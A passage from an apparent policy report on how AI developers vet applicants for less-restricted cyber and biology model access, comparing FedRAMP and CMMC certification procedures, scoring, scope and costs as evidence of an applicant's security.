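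- **Indemnity.** The customer covers what OpenAI has to pay third parties because someone used the credentials in violation of the terms. The usual limits on the customer's liability don't apply.

Suppose an approved tester uses the model to break into a competitor's systems, and the competitor wins $5 million from OpenAI in court. Under OpenAI's terms, the tester's employer would have to reimburse OpenAI for the full amount, even if its ordinary contract capped its liability at $1 million. The employer would probably also have to pay if a thief did the damage with stolen credentials, since the terms make it responsible for all activity under its credentials.

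The indemnity gives the customer a reason to guard its access without OpenAI having to specify how. It works best on a customer like a large bank, which has money to lose and lawyers who will read the clause. A five-person consultancy may not have $5 million, and a criminal who applied under a false name expects to disappear before having to pay. The victim also has to trace the attack to the model before the indemnity can apply. Because it is least effective against the most worrying applicants, the indemnity is useful as an addition to an access rule.

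Government users have additional terms. Government Trusted Access for Cyber covers defensive work for an approved government mission or for infrastructure that a government has validated as protected. It forbids offensive operations. Contractors can use it only for that work, so a defense company admitted to help protect a military network can't use it for its general corporate security. Like an assessment boundary, this restriction limits the systems involved, but it also limits the purpose of the work.

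### Google, Microsoft and biology

Google also gave selected cyber defense organizations access to its Gemini 4 Argon model before the general release, through its Fairwind Program, according to PyTorchKR. Early access gives defenders a head start on a model that everyone will later be able to use. A permanently less-restricted version is harder to manage, because the developer has to keep deciding who should have access.

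Microsoft is relevant here mainly because it offers other companies' models. Customers who use Claude through Microsoft's Foundry platform still apply for approval in Anthropic's verification portal, as do customers of Amazon's and Google's cloud services. Because Anthropic handles approvals for all three, an applicant it has rejected can't turn to a more lenient reseller.

Anthropic and OpenAI run separate access programs for biology. Approval for cybersecurity work doesn't loosen Claude's biology safeguards, and researchers who want those loosened must apply to Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* directs researchers to that program but doesn't list its criteria. One of OpenAI's biology programs is for its GPT-Rosalind model.

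The separation makes sense because much of the evidence used in one field does not apply to the other. A CVE credit is a good sign that someone does real security research, but it is irrelevant to whether a laboratory should get help with virus engineering. A SOC 2 report would be more relevant, since a stolen password is a problem in either field, but it would not show whether the laboratory has a legitimate project and can handle dangerous materials safely.

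### The government's part in approvals

An executive order of June 2, 2026 set up a voluntary framework with a role for "trusted partners". Ten days later, a mandatory Commerce Department order led Anthropic to disable Mythos 5 and Fable 5, and customers lost access regardless of how good their security was. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026) reports frustration across the cybersecurity and technology industries, while Anthropic was hoping to admit more businesses.

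Anthropic restored Mythos 5 for a set of US organizations that the government had approved. The government then became regularly involved in admission. In August, Anthropic said it was expanding Glasswing together with its US government partners. The expansion focused on organizations that protect critical infrastructure and met "strict security control requirements", which the announcement did not list.

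The same arrangement now applies to Specialized Access. Anthropic reviews every application in depth "in collaboration with the US government", so it sets no target for how long a review takes. Existing Glasswing members don't need a new approval for current models. Anthropic doesn't say which checks the government performs or who decides when the two disagree, so an applicant can't tell whether it was refused because of its security, its ownership or something else.

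The US government thus helps choose who gets the most powerful access, but Anthropic's list of evidence doesn't include the government's two best-known security certification programs. This may be because few applicants have either certification. One program covers cloud services sold to federal agencies, and the other covers Pentagon contractors. A regional hospital doesn't sell such services and a Danish power company has probably never bid for a Pentagon contract, but both may have good reasons to want the model.

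## How a FedRAMP certification is earned and what it would show about an AI customer

Most organizations that want a less-restricted model don't sell cloud services, so FedRAMP certification wouldn't work as a general entry requirement. But many federal agencies need to judge the security of the same companies, much as AI developers do, so some of FedRAMP's methods would be useful to a developer even where the certificate is not.

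The program offers two types of certification. The older, *Rev5*, is named after the fifth revision of NIST's control catalogue, Special Publication 800-53. FedRAMP is opening the newer type, *20x*, as Rev5 closes.

### The Rev5 path

A cloud provider earns a Rev5 certification in roughly six steps:

1. The provider picks an impact level (low, moderate or high). The levels measure how badly an agency would suffer if its information leaked, changed without permission or became unavailable. FedRAMP's *Choosing a Certification Class* explains that the worst of the three sets the overall level, so a system that scores low on two and moderate on the third counts as moderate.
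2. It documents how the service meets each control in the NIST baseline for that level. Elevate Consult's *FedRAMP Controls* puts the 2023 baselines at 156 controls for low, 323 for moderate and 410 for high. FedRAMP updated the baselines in 2026, so the current numbers may differ.
3. An independent assessor writes a test plan, examines the controls and reports the results.
4. The provider finds a federal agency to sponsor it. Some providers reach an informal agreement with an agency before they start the assessment.
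5. The agency reviews the evidence and decides whether to grant an authorization to operate, in which a senior official explicitly accepts the security risks, as GSA's *Cloud Security* describes it. FedRAMP then checks that the package is complete.
6. FedRAMP lists the service as certified in its public Marketplace. Other agencies can now use the same evidence, and the sponsor becomes just another customer.

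Finding a sponsor depends on whether an agency wants to buy the product, which has little to do with security. FedRAMP's *Choosing a Certification Path* describes a temporary route for providers that lost their sponsors while the government was cutting contracts. Some had already completed a full assessment, and losing the sponsor did not make their services less secure. Providers could once go through a central panel, the Joint Authorization Board, instead of a single sponsor, but by late 2024 it had been shut for nearly a year (FedRAMP, 2025). If an AI developer required Rev5 certification, federal purchasing decisions would partly determine who could apply.

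FedRAMP is also critical of the evidence that Rev5 produces. In a description of its certification labels, it called Rev5 a point-in-time assessment "based primarily on a review of filed paperwork". FedRAMP was promoting 20x as the replacement at the time, and Rev5 assessors do test controls. But a provider with 323 controls to document has to write a lot, and its description of a login system can remain on file after the system has been replaced.

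### What the four classes measure

In 2026 FedRAMP replaced the three impact levels in its certifications with four classes, which apply to both Rev5 and 20x. Agencies still use the impact levels for their own systems. The table shows roughly how the classes correspond to the levels, but FedRAMP tells agencies not to treat a class as a direct substitute for a level.

| Class | Nearest older designation | Controls in the 2023 baseline | What FedRAMP presumes the evidence is adequate for | Available under 20x |
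|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | FedRAMP Ready, a preliminary status | None | Pilots, public information, very few users | Since August 3, 2026 |
| B | Low | 156 | Most low-impact systems | Since August 31, 2026 |
| C | Moderate | 323 | Most low- and moderate-impact systems | Since August 31, 2026 |
| D | High | 410 | Most systems at any impact level, except classified ones | Planned for early 2027, after a pilot |

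FedRAMP says that its classes indicate "the level of assurance provided, not the level of security". A Class C provider has promised agencies more information, more often, than a Class B provider has, but its service is not necessarily harder to break into. The classes are easily mistaken for a security ranking, and Davis Wright Tremaine describe them as representing "the level of security to be provided by the cloud service".

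FedRAMP says that many services with excellent security stop at Class A or B, because supplying more evidence would raise their government prices above their commercial ones. An AI developer that ranked applicants by class would therefore be ranking them partly by how much they wanted government business.

### Key Security Indicators and machine-readable evidence

Under 20x, a provider reports on *Key Security Indicators*, short statements of what its security measures should achieve. One indicator in FedRAMP's *Key Security Indicators* (2026) is that staff should log in with secure passwordless methods where feasible, and otherwise with strong passwords and multi-factor authentication that resists phishing. FedRAMP links this indicator to 17 entries in the NIST catalogue. Elevate Consult's *FedRAMP 20x Class C Certification Rules Reference* counts 46 indicators and 158 rules for Class C.

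For Class C, FedRAMP (2026) requires at least two automated methods of checking each indicator, or at least 92 in total if no method covers more than one indicator. For the login indicator, a provider might run one program that lists every account without a hardware key and another that tries to log in with only a password, which should fail. The provider supplies much of its evidence in JSON, a text format that other software can read. If the first program found that 3 of 400 accounts had no hardware key, an agency's software could pick up that number without anyone reading a report.

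The evidence also has to be recent. The provider must have verified the whole package within seven days before applying, and an independent assessor must have finished an assessment within the previous three months. If the assessment is three to nine months old, the assessor can limit the new review to what has changed. FedRAMP also requires reports after approval, which matter more for monitoring than for admission.

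All this makes a Class C certificate under 20x considerably better evidence than a written narrative. But the provider still designs the automated checks, so the assessor has to establish that they test the right thing. For example, a check for missing hardware keys that covers only employees' accounts will miss a contractor's account that lacks one.

Class A requires much less. FedRAMP accepts a SOC 2 Type II report, or one of two government-oriented assessments, from the past 12 months. The provider adds its own account of seven indicators, which cover login methods, account management, network traffic, logging of changes, encryption or similar protection of information, staff training and incident response. A FedRAMP-recognized assessor may verify this package before the provider submits it, but doesn't have to. An access rule that accepted any "FedRAMP certified" applicant could therefore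 admit one before an independent assessor had checked its account of those seven indicators. FedRAMP does review the application, and independent assessments follow each year.

No class of 20x requires an agency sponsor. Providers apply directly to FedRAMP, so they don't depend on one agency's purchasing plans. They still have to list the product in the Marketplace first and describe how agencies would use it.

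### The changeover and the number of certified services

The current requirements come from the Consolidated Rules for 2026, which FedRAMP released in June. According to FedRAMP's *Propelling Change* (2026), the rules become mandatory for everyone on January 1, 2027, with grace periods for some requirements, and FedRAMP stops accepting applications for new Rev5 certifications on June 11, 2027. In *Time for a Change* (2026), Crowell & Moring expects existing Rev5 certifications to end by December 31, 2028. A developer that writes "FedRAMP Moderate" into a contract now would be using a retired name for a type of certification that FedRAMP is phasing out.

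By mid-November 2026, FedRAMP counted 559 certified services, 39 of them under 20x. Just over 350 had completed the process in the program's first 13 years, so growth has been much faster lately. The number of certified companies is presumably lower, since one company can certify several products.

Most 20x certifications date from the pilot stage. Will (2026), in *FedRAMP 20x picks up steam with first full ‘Class C’ certification*, reported that the AI search company Perplexity was the first to earn a Class C certification under the full rules. At that point, seven products held Class A certifications and none held a full Class B certification. Another 12 had pilot certifications in Class B and about 14 in Class C, including OpenAI's ChatGPT. Nearly 100 more products, including some of Anthropic's, were in the process of getting certified.

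AI developers get FedRAMP certification as sellers. OpenAI's certification helps an agency decide whether to use ChatGPT, but it has no bearing on whether that agency, or anyone else, should get one of OpenAI's less-restricted models. The developers who run trusted access programs therefore have recent experience of what certification demands.

### What falls inside the boundary

FedRAMP's *Minimum Assessment Scope* (2026) tells providers to include every resource likely to handle federal customer data or affect its confidentiality, integrity or availability. For certification purposes, those resources make up the cloud service. Schellman, an assessment firm, says that the provider decides which resources meet this test and that no others need to be included.

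This is a sensible rule for protecting federal data, because an agency has no reason to pay for an inspection of systems its supplier uses only for unrelated work, such as designing advertisements. But the people who use a less-restricted model may work on systems that don't handle that data.

Perplexity's certificate, for example, covers the Perplexity Enterprise and API Platform. If its security team applied for a less-restricted model to attack that platform and find its flaws, the certificate would be good evidence about the platform but might be no evidence about the laptops the testers used to reach the model. An engineer's laptop that can change the live service probably belongs inside the boundary, because someone who stole it could affect federal data. But if the testers worked on a separate copy of the platform, from laptops that couldn't reach the live one, Perplexity could leave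 those laptops out of the boundary.

A few requirements do reach further into the company. For instance, the training indicator includes general security training for all employees. Such training is weak evidence about the security of any particular tester's laptop.

The certificate fits best when the model runs inside the certified service. If a company sells agencies a product that uses a less-restricted model in the background to find and patch software flaws, the systems that hold the model's credentials would probably be inside the boundary, since whoever controlled them could tamper with the agencies' patches. The developer could check part of this from outside, because the Marketplace has listed the third-party resources within each product's boundary and how the product uses them since November 2, according to FedRAMP's changelog (2026).

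Even then, the certificate may apply only to a separate government version of the product. Rev5 typically led providers to build such a version, called a "gov cloud", which may be quite different from the systems their commercial customers use. FedRAMP designed 20x so that providers could certify their ordinary commercial service instead. A developer is therefore likely to learn more about how a company normally operates from a 20x certificate than from a Rev5 one.

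A bank, a hospital or a penetration testing firm that sells no cloud service has nothing to submit for FedRAMP certification. A hospital could at most buy certified products, but the certificates would belong to its suppliers. The hospital might still let a former employee keep an account on a certified email service for months.

### Methods that a developer could borrow

The most valuable part of FedRAMP for AI developers is probably that many buyers can reuse one assessment. A 2022 law, the FedRAMP Authorization Act, created what FedRAMP's *Updating to 2026 Rules* calls a "statutory presumption" that certifications are adequate. In practice, an agency starts by accepting the existing evidence and does not repeat the assessment. It still has to decide whether the service suits its own data, settings and tolerance for risk, and FedRAMP does not accept any risk on its behalf.

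Suppose 500 organizations each want less-restricted models from three developers. If every developer assesses every applicant's security, they will do 1,500 assessments and often ask the same questions about login methods and staff devices. If they shared assessments, they would need only 500, plus a shorter review by each developer of how each applicant plans to use its model. But if an assessor missed a weakness at a bank, all three developers would be relying on the same mistaken assessment.

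The logic of sharing seems sound, but federal agencies' experience isn't yet strong evidence of how much work reuse saves. FedRAMP removed the figures on reuse from public view in July 2026, and Will quotes it as saying that it lacks the data to show properly how widely agencies use the pilot-certified products.

The public register is also worth borrowing. A Marketplace entry shows a product's status, its certification class and type, and the date it was first certified. Since July it has also shown the certification's history and whether the provider is under a corrective action plan. A buyer can check the entry instead of trusting a PDF from the seller, so a forged certificate would be nearly useless.

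Publishing a register of organizations approved for less-restricted models would help thieves identify whose credentials were worth stealing. Developers could instead let one another query the register privately and still catch an applicant that claimed an approval it never had.

Finally, FedRAMP's classes require more evidence when more is at stake, and Class A is a practical model for the lower end. It starts from a report that many companies already have and adds a few specific questions. FedRAMP warns providers that answering these with "see SOC 2 report" is "not particularly helpful", and asks for a summary that a reviewer can understand on its own. An AI developer could also start from an existing report and add questions about the accounts and devices that will have access to the model. It would need to write these questions itself, because the seven indicators for Class A do not include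 background checks or company-controlled devices, two of the controls that Anthropic wants for Red Team Access.

### The case for giving FedRAMP weight

FedRAMP's defenders would point to its purpose, which the White House budget office's *Modernizing the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program* (2024) describes as a standardized, reusable approach to assessing cloud services, run by experts who can test providers' claims. GovLoop's *Making the Most of FedRAMP* notes that a growing number of state and local governments use the same requirements, although only federal agencies have to, and credits the requirements with saving time and money.

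FedRAMP's common baseline is an advantage over SOC 2, under which companies choose their own controls. Any two Class C providers under 20x have answered the same 46 indicators. FedRAMP also wants the assessor to write a candid summary of what they examined, where the service worked as described, and where it failed or the findings remained in dispute. A developer could learn more from the failures and disputes than from the certificate.

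Accountability is also stronger. The provider must submit its own application and is responsible for the accuracy of the whole package, including the parts a consultant or assessor supplied. FedRAMP says it has little power to enforce its rules beyond requesting corrective action, but a provider that doesn't adopt the 2026 rules will lose its certification, and its federal customers will be able to see the loss. The assessor can still be wrong, and critics have disputed some past approvals.

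The defenders' arguments are good reasons to accept FedRAMP certification from applicants that have it. A company that can keep dozens of indicators under automatic checks evidently employs people who understand security, and some of their habits probably carry over to systems outside the certification boundary. Anthropic already accepts an annual report as proof that an in-house red team's organization has a security program, and a Class C certificate is much better proof. Anthropic could reasonably add the certificate to the evidence it accepts, as long as applicants without one can still use the alternatives and every applicant has to show separately how it secures its laptops.

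## How a CMMC assessment works and why its third-party stage was suspended

CMMC is closer than FedRAMP to the assessment an AI developer wants, because it examines the systems a company's own staff use, whether or not the company sells a cloud service. The US Defense Department created it after finding that many contractors lacked required security measures. But in July 2026, four months before third-party assessments were due to become a common condition of winning contracts, the department suspended them and went back to relying mostly on contractors' own statements about their security.

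### Three levels of protection

A contractor's level depends on the information it handles. *Federal contract information* is non-public material that a company receives or produces under a government contract. *Controlled unclassified information*, or CUI, is more sensitive. It isn't classified, but a law, regulation or government-wide policy requires or permits agencies to restrict how people handle and share it. Technical drawings of a missile part are a typical example, and they can be CUI even if the contractor made them.

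The table takes the levels from the government's online text of the program's rule, *Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) Program* (eCFR, 2024), and the current requirements from a description by the office of the Defense Department's chief information officer (DoD CIO).

| Level | Information | Requirements | Assessor under the 2024 rule | Assessor since July 13, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
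| 1 | Federal contract information | 15 basic measures | The company itself, every year | The same |
| 2 | CUI | 110, from NIST Special Publication 800-171 | The company itself or an outside firm, depending on the contract | The company itself, every three years |
| 3 | CUI in high-priority programs | The same 110, plus 24 from Special Publication 800-172 | Government assessors, after a perfect Level 2 score from an outside firm | Suspended |

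Level 2 is the most relevant to AI access. Its 110 requirements include rules on logins, staff screening, security training, incident response and locked doors. Cyber AB (2026), the nonprofit that accredits CMMC's outside assessors, counts 320 objectives within those requirements. To check multi-factor authentication, for instance, an assessor has to identify the accounts with administrator powers, then check how people log in to those accounts and to ordinary ones. A company meets a requirement only if it satisfies every applicable objective, and a draft policy doesn't count as evidence.

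An outside assessment needs at least three certified assessors. They examine policies and technical records, interview employees and test selected measures, according to *What the CMMC Pause Means for the Defense Industrial Base* (2026), an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS. In a self-assessment, the company's own staff judge whether it meets the same 110 requirements.

### Drawing the boundary around CUI

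The assessment boundary includes any system that processes, stores or transmits CUI, any system that protects those systems, and any system that the company has not isolated from them. An office network with an open connection to the server that holds the missile drawings is therefore inside the boundary, even if nobody keeps a drawing on that network.

A company can therefore shrink its assessment by moving CUI into an isolated area, often called an enclave. The Cyber AB did this, using a separate version of Microsoft's cloud for government work. An enclave often improves security because fewer people and machines can reach the sensitive data, but it also makes the certificate less informative about the rest of the company.

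The boundary can also grow too large. CSIS reports that large contractors have imposed Level 2 on small subcontractors that don't currently need CUI, in case they need it later. One reason is that the government marks its information inconsistently, so companies can't always tell which documents are CUI and which computers belong in the assessment. The Office of Advocacy at the federal Small Business Administration (SBA) called this uncertainty the "most frequently cited concern" among small companies, according to *CMMC News 2026* (2026), a record kept by Secureframe, which sells compliance software.

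### How the scoring works

A Level 2 score starts at 110, and the assessor subtracts points for each unmet requirement. eCFR's *CMMC Scoring Methodology* sets the values by how much damage a gap could do:

- 42 requirements cost five points each, because a gap could lead to serious exploitation of the network or theft of CUI.
- 14 cost three points each, because a gap would have a specific and confined effect.
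- 51 cost one point each, because a gap would have a limited or indirect effect.
- Two cost three or five points, depending on how much the company has done. A company with no multi-factor authentication loses five points, and one that uses it only for remote and administrator logins loses three. The other is encryption, which costs three points if it exists but lacks federal validation.

The remaining requirement is a *system security plan*, a document describing the systems in the assessment. It has no point value because an assessor can't complete the assessment without it. A company that had the plan but met none of the other requirements would score −203.

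A company needs to meet all 110 requirements for final Level 2 status. If it has a few gaps, it can get *conditional* status and fix them later, under conditions in the part of the rule reproduced by CustomsMobile:

1. The score is at least 88, which is 80% of 110.
2. Each remaining gap is worth only one point, except that a company may defer the three-point gap for unvalidated encryption.
3. None of the gaps is on a short list that companies may never defer. The list includes control of external connections, control of what the company posts publicly, the system security plan and escorts for visitors.

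The company then has 180 days to close the gaps.

Suppose a contractor has no multi-factor authentication (5 points), doesn't scan its systems for known flaws (5), doesn't make staff aware of security risks (5) and doesn't screen employees before giving them access to CUI (3). It also has seven one-point gaps, so it loses 25 points, scores 85 and fails. Fixing three of the small gaps would raise the score to 88, but the contractor would still fail, because it can't defer any of the four larger ones. If it fixed those four instead, it would score 103 and could defer the other seven, provided none was on the short list.

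A second contractor meets every requirement except that it lets visitors walk around unescorted. It scores 109 but fails because it can't defer that requirement. A third scores 88 because it has 22 one-point gaps, but it can defer all of them, so it gets conditional status. The second contractor is probably more secure than the third. An AI developer that ranked applicants by CMMC score would be misusing the score, which mainly determines who may finish the work later.

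The second condition is the more useful one to copy. A company can't defer a five-point gap, so it can't make up for missing multi-factor authentication by doing well on everything else. An access rule should treat the few controls that matter most the same way.

A company can score the full 110 without having every measure in place on every machine. Requirements that don't apply count as met, as do permanent exceptions described in its security plan and temporary deficiencies it is properly tracking and fixing.

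### Three years of validity

Level 2 status lasts three years. If a company first receives conditional status, the three years start then, so a company that takes the full 180 days to reach final status holds it for about two and a half years. A senior official must affirm every year that the company still complies, or the status lapses.

This yearly affirmation is an attestation, even if an outside firm did the original assessment. An AI developer looking at the certificate two years after the assessment is relying partly on the official's signature. The Cyber AB also says that a company has to pay for another complete outside assessment after any significant change to its certified network, which discourages improvements. The Cyber AB wants assessors to be able to check only what has changed, much as FedRAMP sometimes allows.

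### The suspension of July 13, 2026

Defense contractors that handle CUI have had to follow NIST's requirements since 2017, so CMMC mostly added a way to check that they do. The department planned to introduce it in four phases. Contracts began to require self-assessments on November 10, 2025. A year later, many contractors with CUI would have needed an outside assessment to win a contract, and the requirements would have applied to all covered contracts by late 2028.

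The department halted this plan on July 13, 2026. In two memoranda that day, it told contracting officers to remove outside and government assessments from open solicitations as soon as possible (Fuentes, Nagel and colleagues, 2026, *DOW Suspends CMMC Phase II Requirements*). Officers were to remove them from existing contracts before the next option period or scheduled administrative change. A contract's old terms applied until an officer amended it.

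Self-assessments, yearly affirmations, the 110 requirements and the duty to report cyber incidents within 72 hours all stayed in force. The department also kept the right to send its own assessors to selected companies.

Fuentes and colleagues, lawyers at Holland & Knight, wrote that the department could still require an outside assessment for a particular contract. The 2024 rule did give it that discretion during the first phase. But the department's website now says that CMMC "may only require self-assessments", which is probably the better guide to what contracting officers will do.

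### The department's reasons

Officials justified the suspension mainly by the burden of the requirements. In the Department of War's *War Department Changes Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification Requirements* (2026), chief information officer Kirsten Davies said that the requirements were prohibitively expensive, especially for small businesses, and that there were too few assessors to meet the November deadline. Michael Duffey, the under secretary for acquisition, said the department needed its suppliers to produce faster and was keeping companies that would otherwise have left the market.

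Davies's memo called the program a "compliance checklist" that was "structurally incompatible" with the need for more suppliers, according to The Next Web's *Pentagon pauses the cyber audit rule that was pushing small suppliers out*. SBA administrator Kelly Loeffler supported the suspension and called CMMC an "untenable barrier" for small companies.

These reasons suggest that the checks cost too much and that the department couldn't carry them out on time. They don't imply that outside assessors were bad at finding weaknesses. An AI developer with a few hundred applicants for its most powerful access would have much less trouble completing the checks on time.

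The argument about cost is also weaker than it looks. CSIS points out that some critics confuse the price of an assessment with the larger price of meeting the requirements. A contractor without multi-factor authentication has to buy it whether or not an assessor checks. Unless a company was planning not to meet the requirements, the suspension therefore mainly saves it assessors' fees and the time spent preparing evidence.

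Davies made a different criticism in September: "Compliance doesn't equal security." She told a conference that the department wanted to move away from "point-in-time assessments" and that CMMC ignored the resilience of manufacturing equipment, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon pores over heaps of industry feedback on CMMC reform* (2026). Both points seem fair. But a self-assessment also takes place at a point in time, and the people making it have an interest in the result. If stale evidence is the problem, the remedy is to check more often, which an outside firm could also do.

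### Replies from assessors and contractors

The Cyber AB did not learn of the suspension in advance. In a reply sent to the department on August 14, it mainly argued that there are only three ways to find out whether contractors comply: ask them, send government inspectors or send accredited private firms. It said that asking contractors had already failed and that the government couldn't carry out enough inspections itself.

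The Cyber AB exists to run the third option, so its view of the alternatives isn't neutral. Its account of its own self-assessments is more persuasive. It had to meet the same 110 requirements and admitted that its self-assessments were less rigorous than the practice assessment and government assessment that followed. It blamed a conflict of interest. The IT staff who grade a company's security are often the people who built it, so any gap they report may look like their own failure. The staff of a company applying for a less-restricted model would have the same incentive to underreport gaps, and would also face a deadline from colleagues who want to start using the model.

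The Cyber AB accepted that the program needed reform and proposed smaller assessment teams, fewer checks for companies with continuous monitoring, and credit for independent certifications a company already holds. It said that multi-factor authentication had been the most valuable control against the attacks defense contractors most often report, and that documentation had been the greatest burden for the least improvement. This is one organization's experience, but it suggests that a developer should ask for login settings before written policies.

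Assessment firms worried about how the department would now prove that contractors were following the rules. Davies acknowledged that the department had not yet resolved this. Universities, which also handle CUI in defense research, asked for more flexible requirements and better access to the department's experts (Cummings, 2026, *EDUCAUSE Responds to CMMC Program Review*).

CSIS thought small companies had a real problem, particularly those that must pay for security before winning their first defense contract. But it noted that stolen weapons data does the same damage whether it comes from a large company or a small one, and suggested grants, loans and narrower assessment boundaries. It expected CMMC to return "in one form or another".

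The department received more than 1,100 responses to its request for comments, totaling over 10,000 pages. Davies said more than half favored the pause and some level of reform. This is weak evidence of what contractors in general think, because the respondents chose to reply and, by Secureframe's count, five of the seven questions were about cost and administrative burden. The Cyber AB also supports "some level of reform". The Professional Services Council, a trade group for government contractors, wanted the department to "improve execution, not to postpone or weaken the requirements".

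### Where CMMC stood in December 2026

The department gave a task force 60 days to review the whole program. Davies declined to name its members but said it included leaders from the department's acquisition, intelligence and legal offices, the SBA and the White House, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon task force to review CMMC hits the ground running* (2026). She promised to publish its report. She and Duffey would not rule out scrapping CMMC.

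By late October the task force had outlined several short- and medium-term steps to address the program's long-standing problems, according to Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026). The department does not appear to have restored the mandatory outside assessments since then. CMMC was still in its self-assessment phase on November 10, the date the outside assessments were to begin.

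The wider federal government may also come to rely on contractors' own attestations, under a rule proposed again in June that would extend protections for CUI to nearly every federal contractor.

Companies can still voluntarily buy an outside assessment. About 2,000 contractors had earned Level 2 certifications from outside firms by August, and some large contractors use CMMC to judge their own suppliers. Secureframe describes two approaches that an AI developer could copy. L3Harris's missile business told suppliers that receive CUI that they could not work on a program without the certification its contract required. Lockheed Martin lets suppliers with Level 2 status skip its cyber risk questionnaire, while suppliers without that status may have to answer more questions.

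Lockheed Martin's approach suits AI access better, because a hospital with no defense contracts could answer the questions instead. But Lockheed Martin accepts self-assessed Level 2 status as well as outside certification. Accepting self-assessments is riskier for an AI developer than for a defense contractor. A supplier that knowingly gives the government a false affirmation can owe triple damages under the False Claims Act, but a false statement made only to a private AI company would not normally carry that penalty.

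A developer that accepts CMMC should therefore ask who did the assessment, whether the status is conditional, when it began and which systems it covers. "Level 2 (Self)" means the company assessed itself, and "Level 2 (C3PAO)" means an accredited outside firm did. Only an outside or government assessment produces a certificate.

### What CMMC fits and what it omits

CMMC's main advantage over FedRAMP is that it can apply to an ordinary organization. An engineering firm with 30 employees can get Level 2 certification for the laptops, login systems and offices it uses every day. Several of the requirements, including staff screening, multi-factor authentication and control over network connections, are close to what Anthropic asks of penetration testing teams.

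A developer could keep CMMC's method but have the boundary protect the credentials for the less-restricted model and any dangerous output, such as working exploits, instead of CUI. For a bank's red team, the boundary would include the testers' laptops, the system that confirms their logins, the server where they store exploits and any network that the bank had not isolated from these. A bank with 10,000 employees but only 20 testers might need an assessment of just a few dozen machines.

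This would fix the boundary, but CMMC would still not check whether an approved tester has the target's permission. Even CMMC's training on spotting insider threats is worth only one point, so a company can defer it for 180 days.

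## What certification costs and how long it takes

Estimates of what a small company pays for a CMMC Level 2 certificate range from about $102,000 to about $594,000. The low estimate covers only proving that security measures exist, while the high one appears to include the cost of the measures themselves. The difference matters for AI access because some applicants already have the measures and others would have to buy them.

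The low figure comes from the Defense Department's cost analysis for the 2024 CMMC rule (Federal Register, 2024). The other schemes in the table have no set price, because each organization negotiates a fee with its auditor or assessor.

| Certification | Cost, without the controls | What determines the time |
|---|---|---|
| SOC 2 Type II | Negotiated | An observation period, commonly 3 to 12 months, and then the auditor's report |
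| ISO/IEC 27001 | Negotiated, with a smaller audit each year | How long the organization needs to get its security management running |
| FedRAMP Rev5 (old path) | Negotiated | The search for a sponsor, the assessment, and reviews by the agency and FedRAMP |
| FedRAMP 20x Class C (new path) | Negotiated | Building the automated checks, the assessment and FedRAMP's review |
| CMMC Level 2, small company assessing itself | $34,277 | About 150 hours of work |
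| CMMC Level 2, small company with an outside assessor | $101,752, including a $31,234 fee | About 120 hours for the assessors and 310 for the company |
| CMMC Level 2, larger company with an outside assessor | $112,345, including a $52,056 fee | About 200 hours for the assessors and 660 for the company |

FedRAMP probably costs more than CMMC, because its old moderate baseline has about three times as many controls and its new path requires providers to build dozens of automated checks.

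### What the durations measure

A company can't hurry the observation period for a SOC 2 Type II report, and the report also takes time to write. The auditor for METR's Type I report, which is simpler, signed it four and a half months after the date the report covers. If a Type II auditor took that long after a six-month observation period, the company would wait ten and a half months in total.

FedRAMP's limits on the age of evidence don't indicate how long certification takes. Perplexity earned the first full Class C certification within about three months of August 31, when FedRAMP (2026) planned to open applications. FedRAMP's review in that case therefore took roughly three months at most, not counting the work Perplexity did before applying. On the old path, the search for a sponsor has no time limit.

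The CMMC hours count time spent working, not time spent waiting. For a small company, the department assumed that three assessors would each work for about a week, and that the company already had all its controls in place and would pass on the first attempt. A company that still had to install multi-factor authentication and separate its networks would need much longer, and the assessors' work would account for almost none of that time.

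### The fee, the preparation and the controls

CSIS divides a small contractor's costs into the assessment, the evidence for it, and repairs to weaknesses the contractor should already have fixed. The assessment fee is smaller than you might expect from the argument about CMMC. PreVeil, which sells compliance software, puts it at $30,000 to $50,000, so the department's figure of $31,234 looks a little low but not unreasonable. PreVeil adds that companies have historically spent another $40,000 to $70,000 on consultants to write the documentation.

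An outside assessment also makes the company do more work of its own. On the department's figures, a small company that hires an assessor spends $67,475 more than one that assesses itself. Less than half of the difference is the assessor's fee, and the rest is extra preparation and time spent with the assessors.

Some of that preparation does little for security. *Reforming CMMC and Reducing Compliance Burden for the DIB* (2026), the Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement's response to the department, includes one company's complaint that consultants and assessors can reach different conclusions about the same system. Contractors then spend money guarding against an assessor's possible preferences instead of fixing known weaknesses. A developer could avoid much of this spending by publishing the exact test for each control, such as "we will try to log in with only a password".

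The department left out the cost of the controls because contractors handling CUI were already required to have them. It did include that cost for Level 3, whose extra requirements were new. It expected a small company to spend $2.7 million on the Level 3 controls and $490,000 a year to maintain them, but only $9,050 on the assessment. This shows that an assessment can be a very small part of the total cost, although Level 3 is an extreme case because it is meant to stop the most capable attackers and government staff do the assessing.

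An estimate of what CMMC adds for defense contractors can fairly leave out the cost of the controls, but an estimate for AI access should include it. A hospital that has never handled CUI has had no duty to meet those 110 requirements, so a developer that demanded CMMC would be imposing the cost of the controls as well as the cost of assessing them.

### Reconciling the CMMC estimates

The high figure comes from the SBA (2026), which said total compliance costs "can reach" about $593,800 for a small firm that needs an outside assessment and about $388,600 for one that can assess itself. The SBA published no method with these numbers, and "can reach" suggests the upper end of a range, so they are poor estimates of what a typical firm pays.

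CSIS attributes the gap between the two agencies' estimates to the cost of the controls, which the department excluded. That probably explains most of the gap, but not all of it. If the controls were the only difference, they would cost about $492,000 for a firm with an outside assessor and about $354,000 for a firm assessing itself, even though both must meet the same 110 requirements. The SBA must therefore have assumed either that outside assessments cost far more than the department estimates, or that the firms needing them start with worse security or have more complicated systems.

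The SBA's figures also weaken its case for suspending the outside assessments, because a firm that switches to self-assessment would still pay about 65% of the cost.

The largest figure in the debate comes from Davies, the department's chief information officer, who said SBA data suggested that CMMC's later phases could cost small and medium-sized firms more than $7 billion a year, according to The Next Web. The department itself estimated about $4.0 billion or $4.2 billion a year, depending on how it discounted future costs, according to the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's audit agency. That estimate covers companies of every size, all three CMMC levels and the government's expenses.

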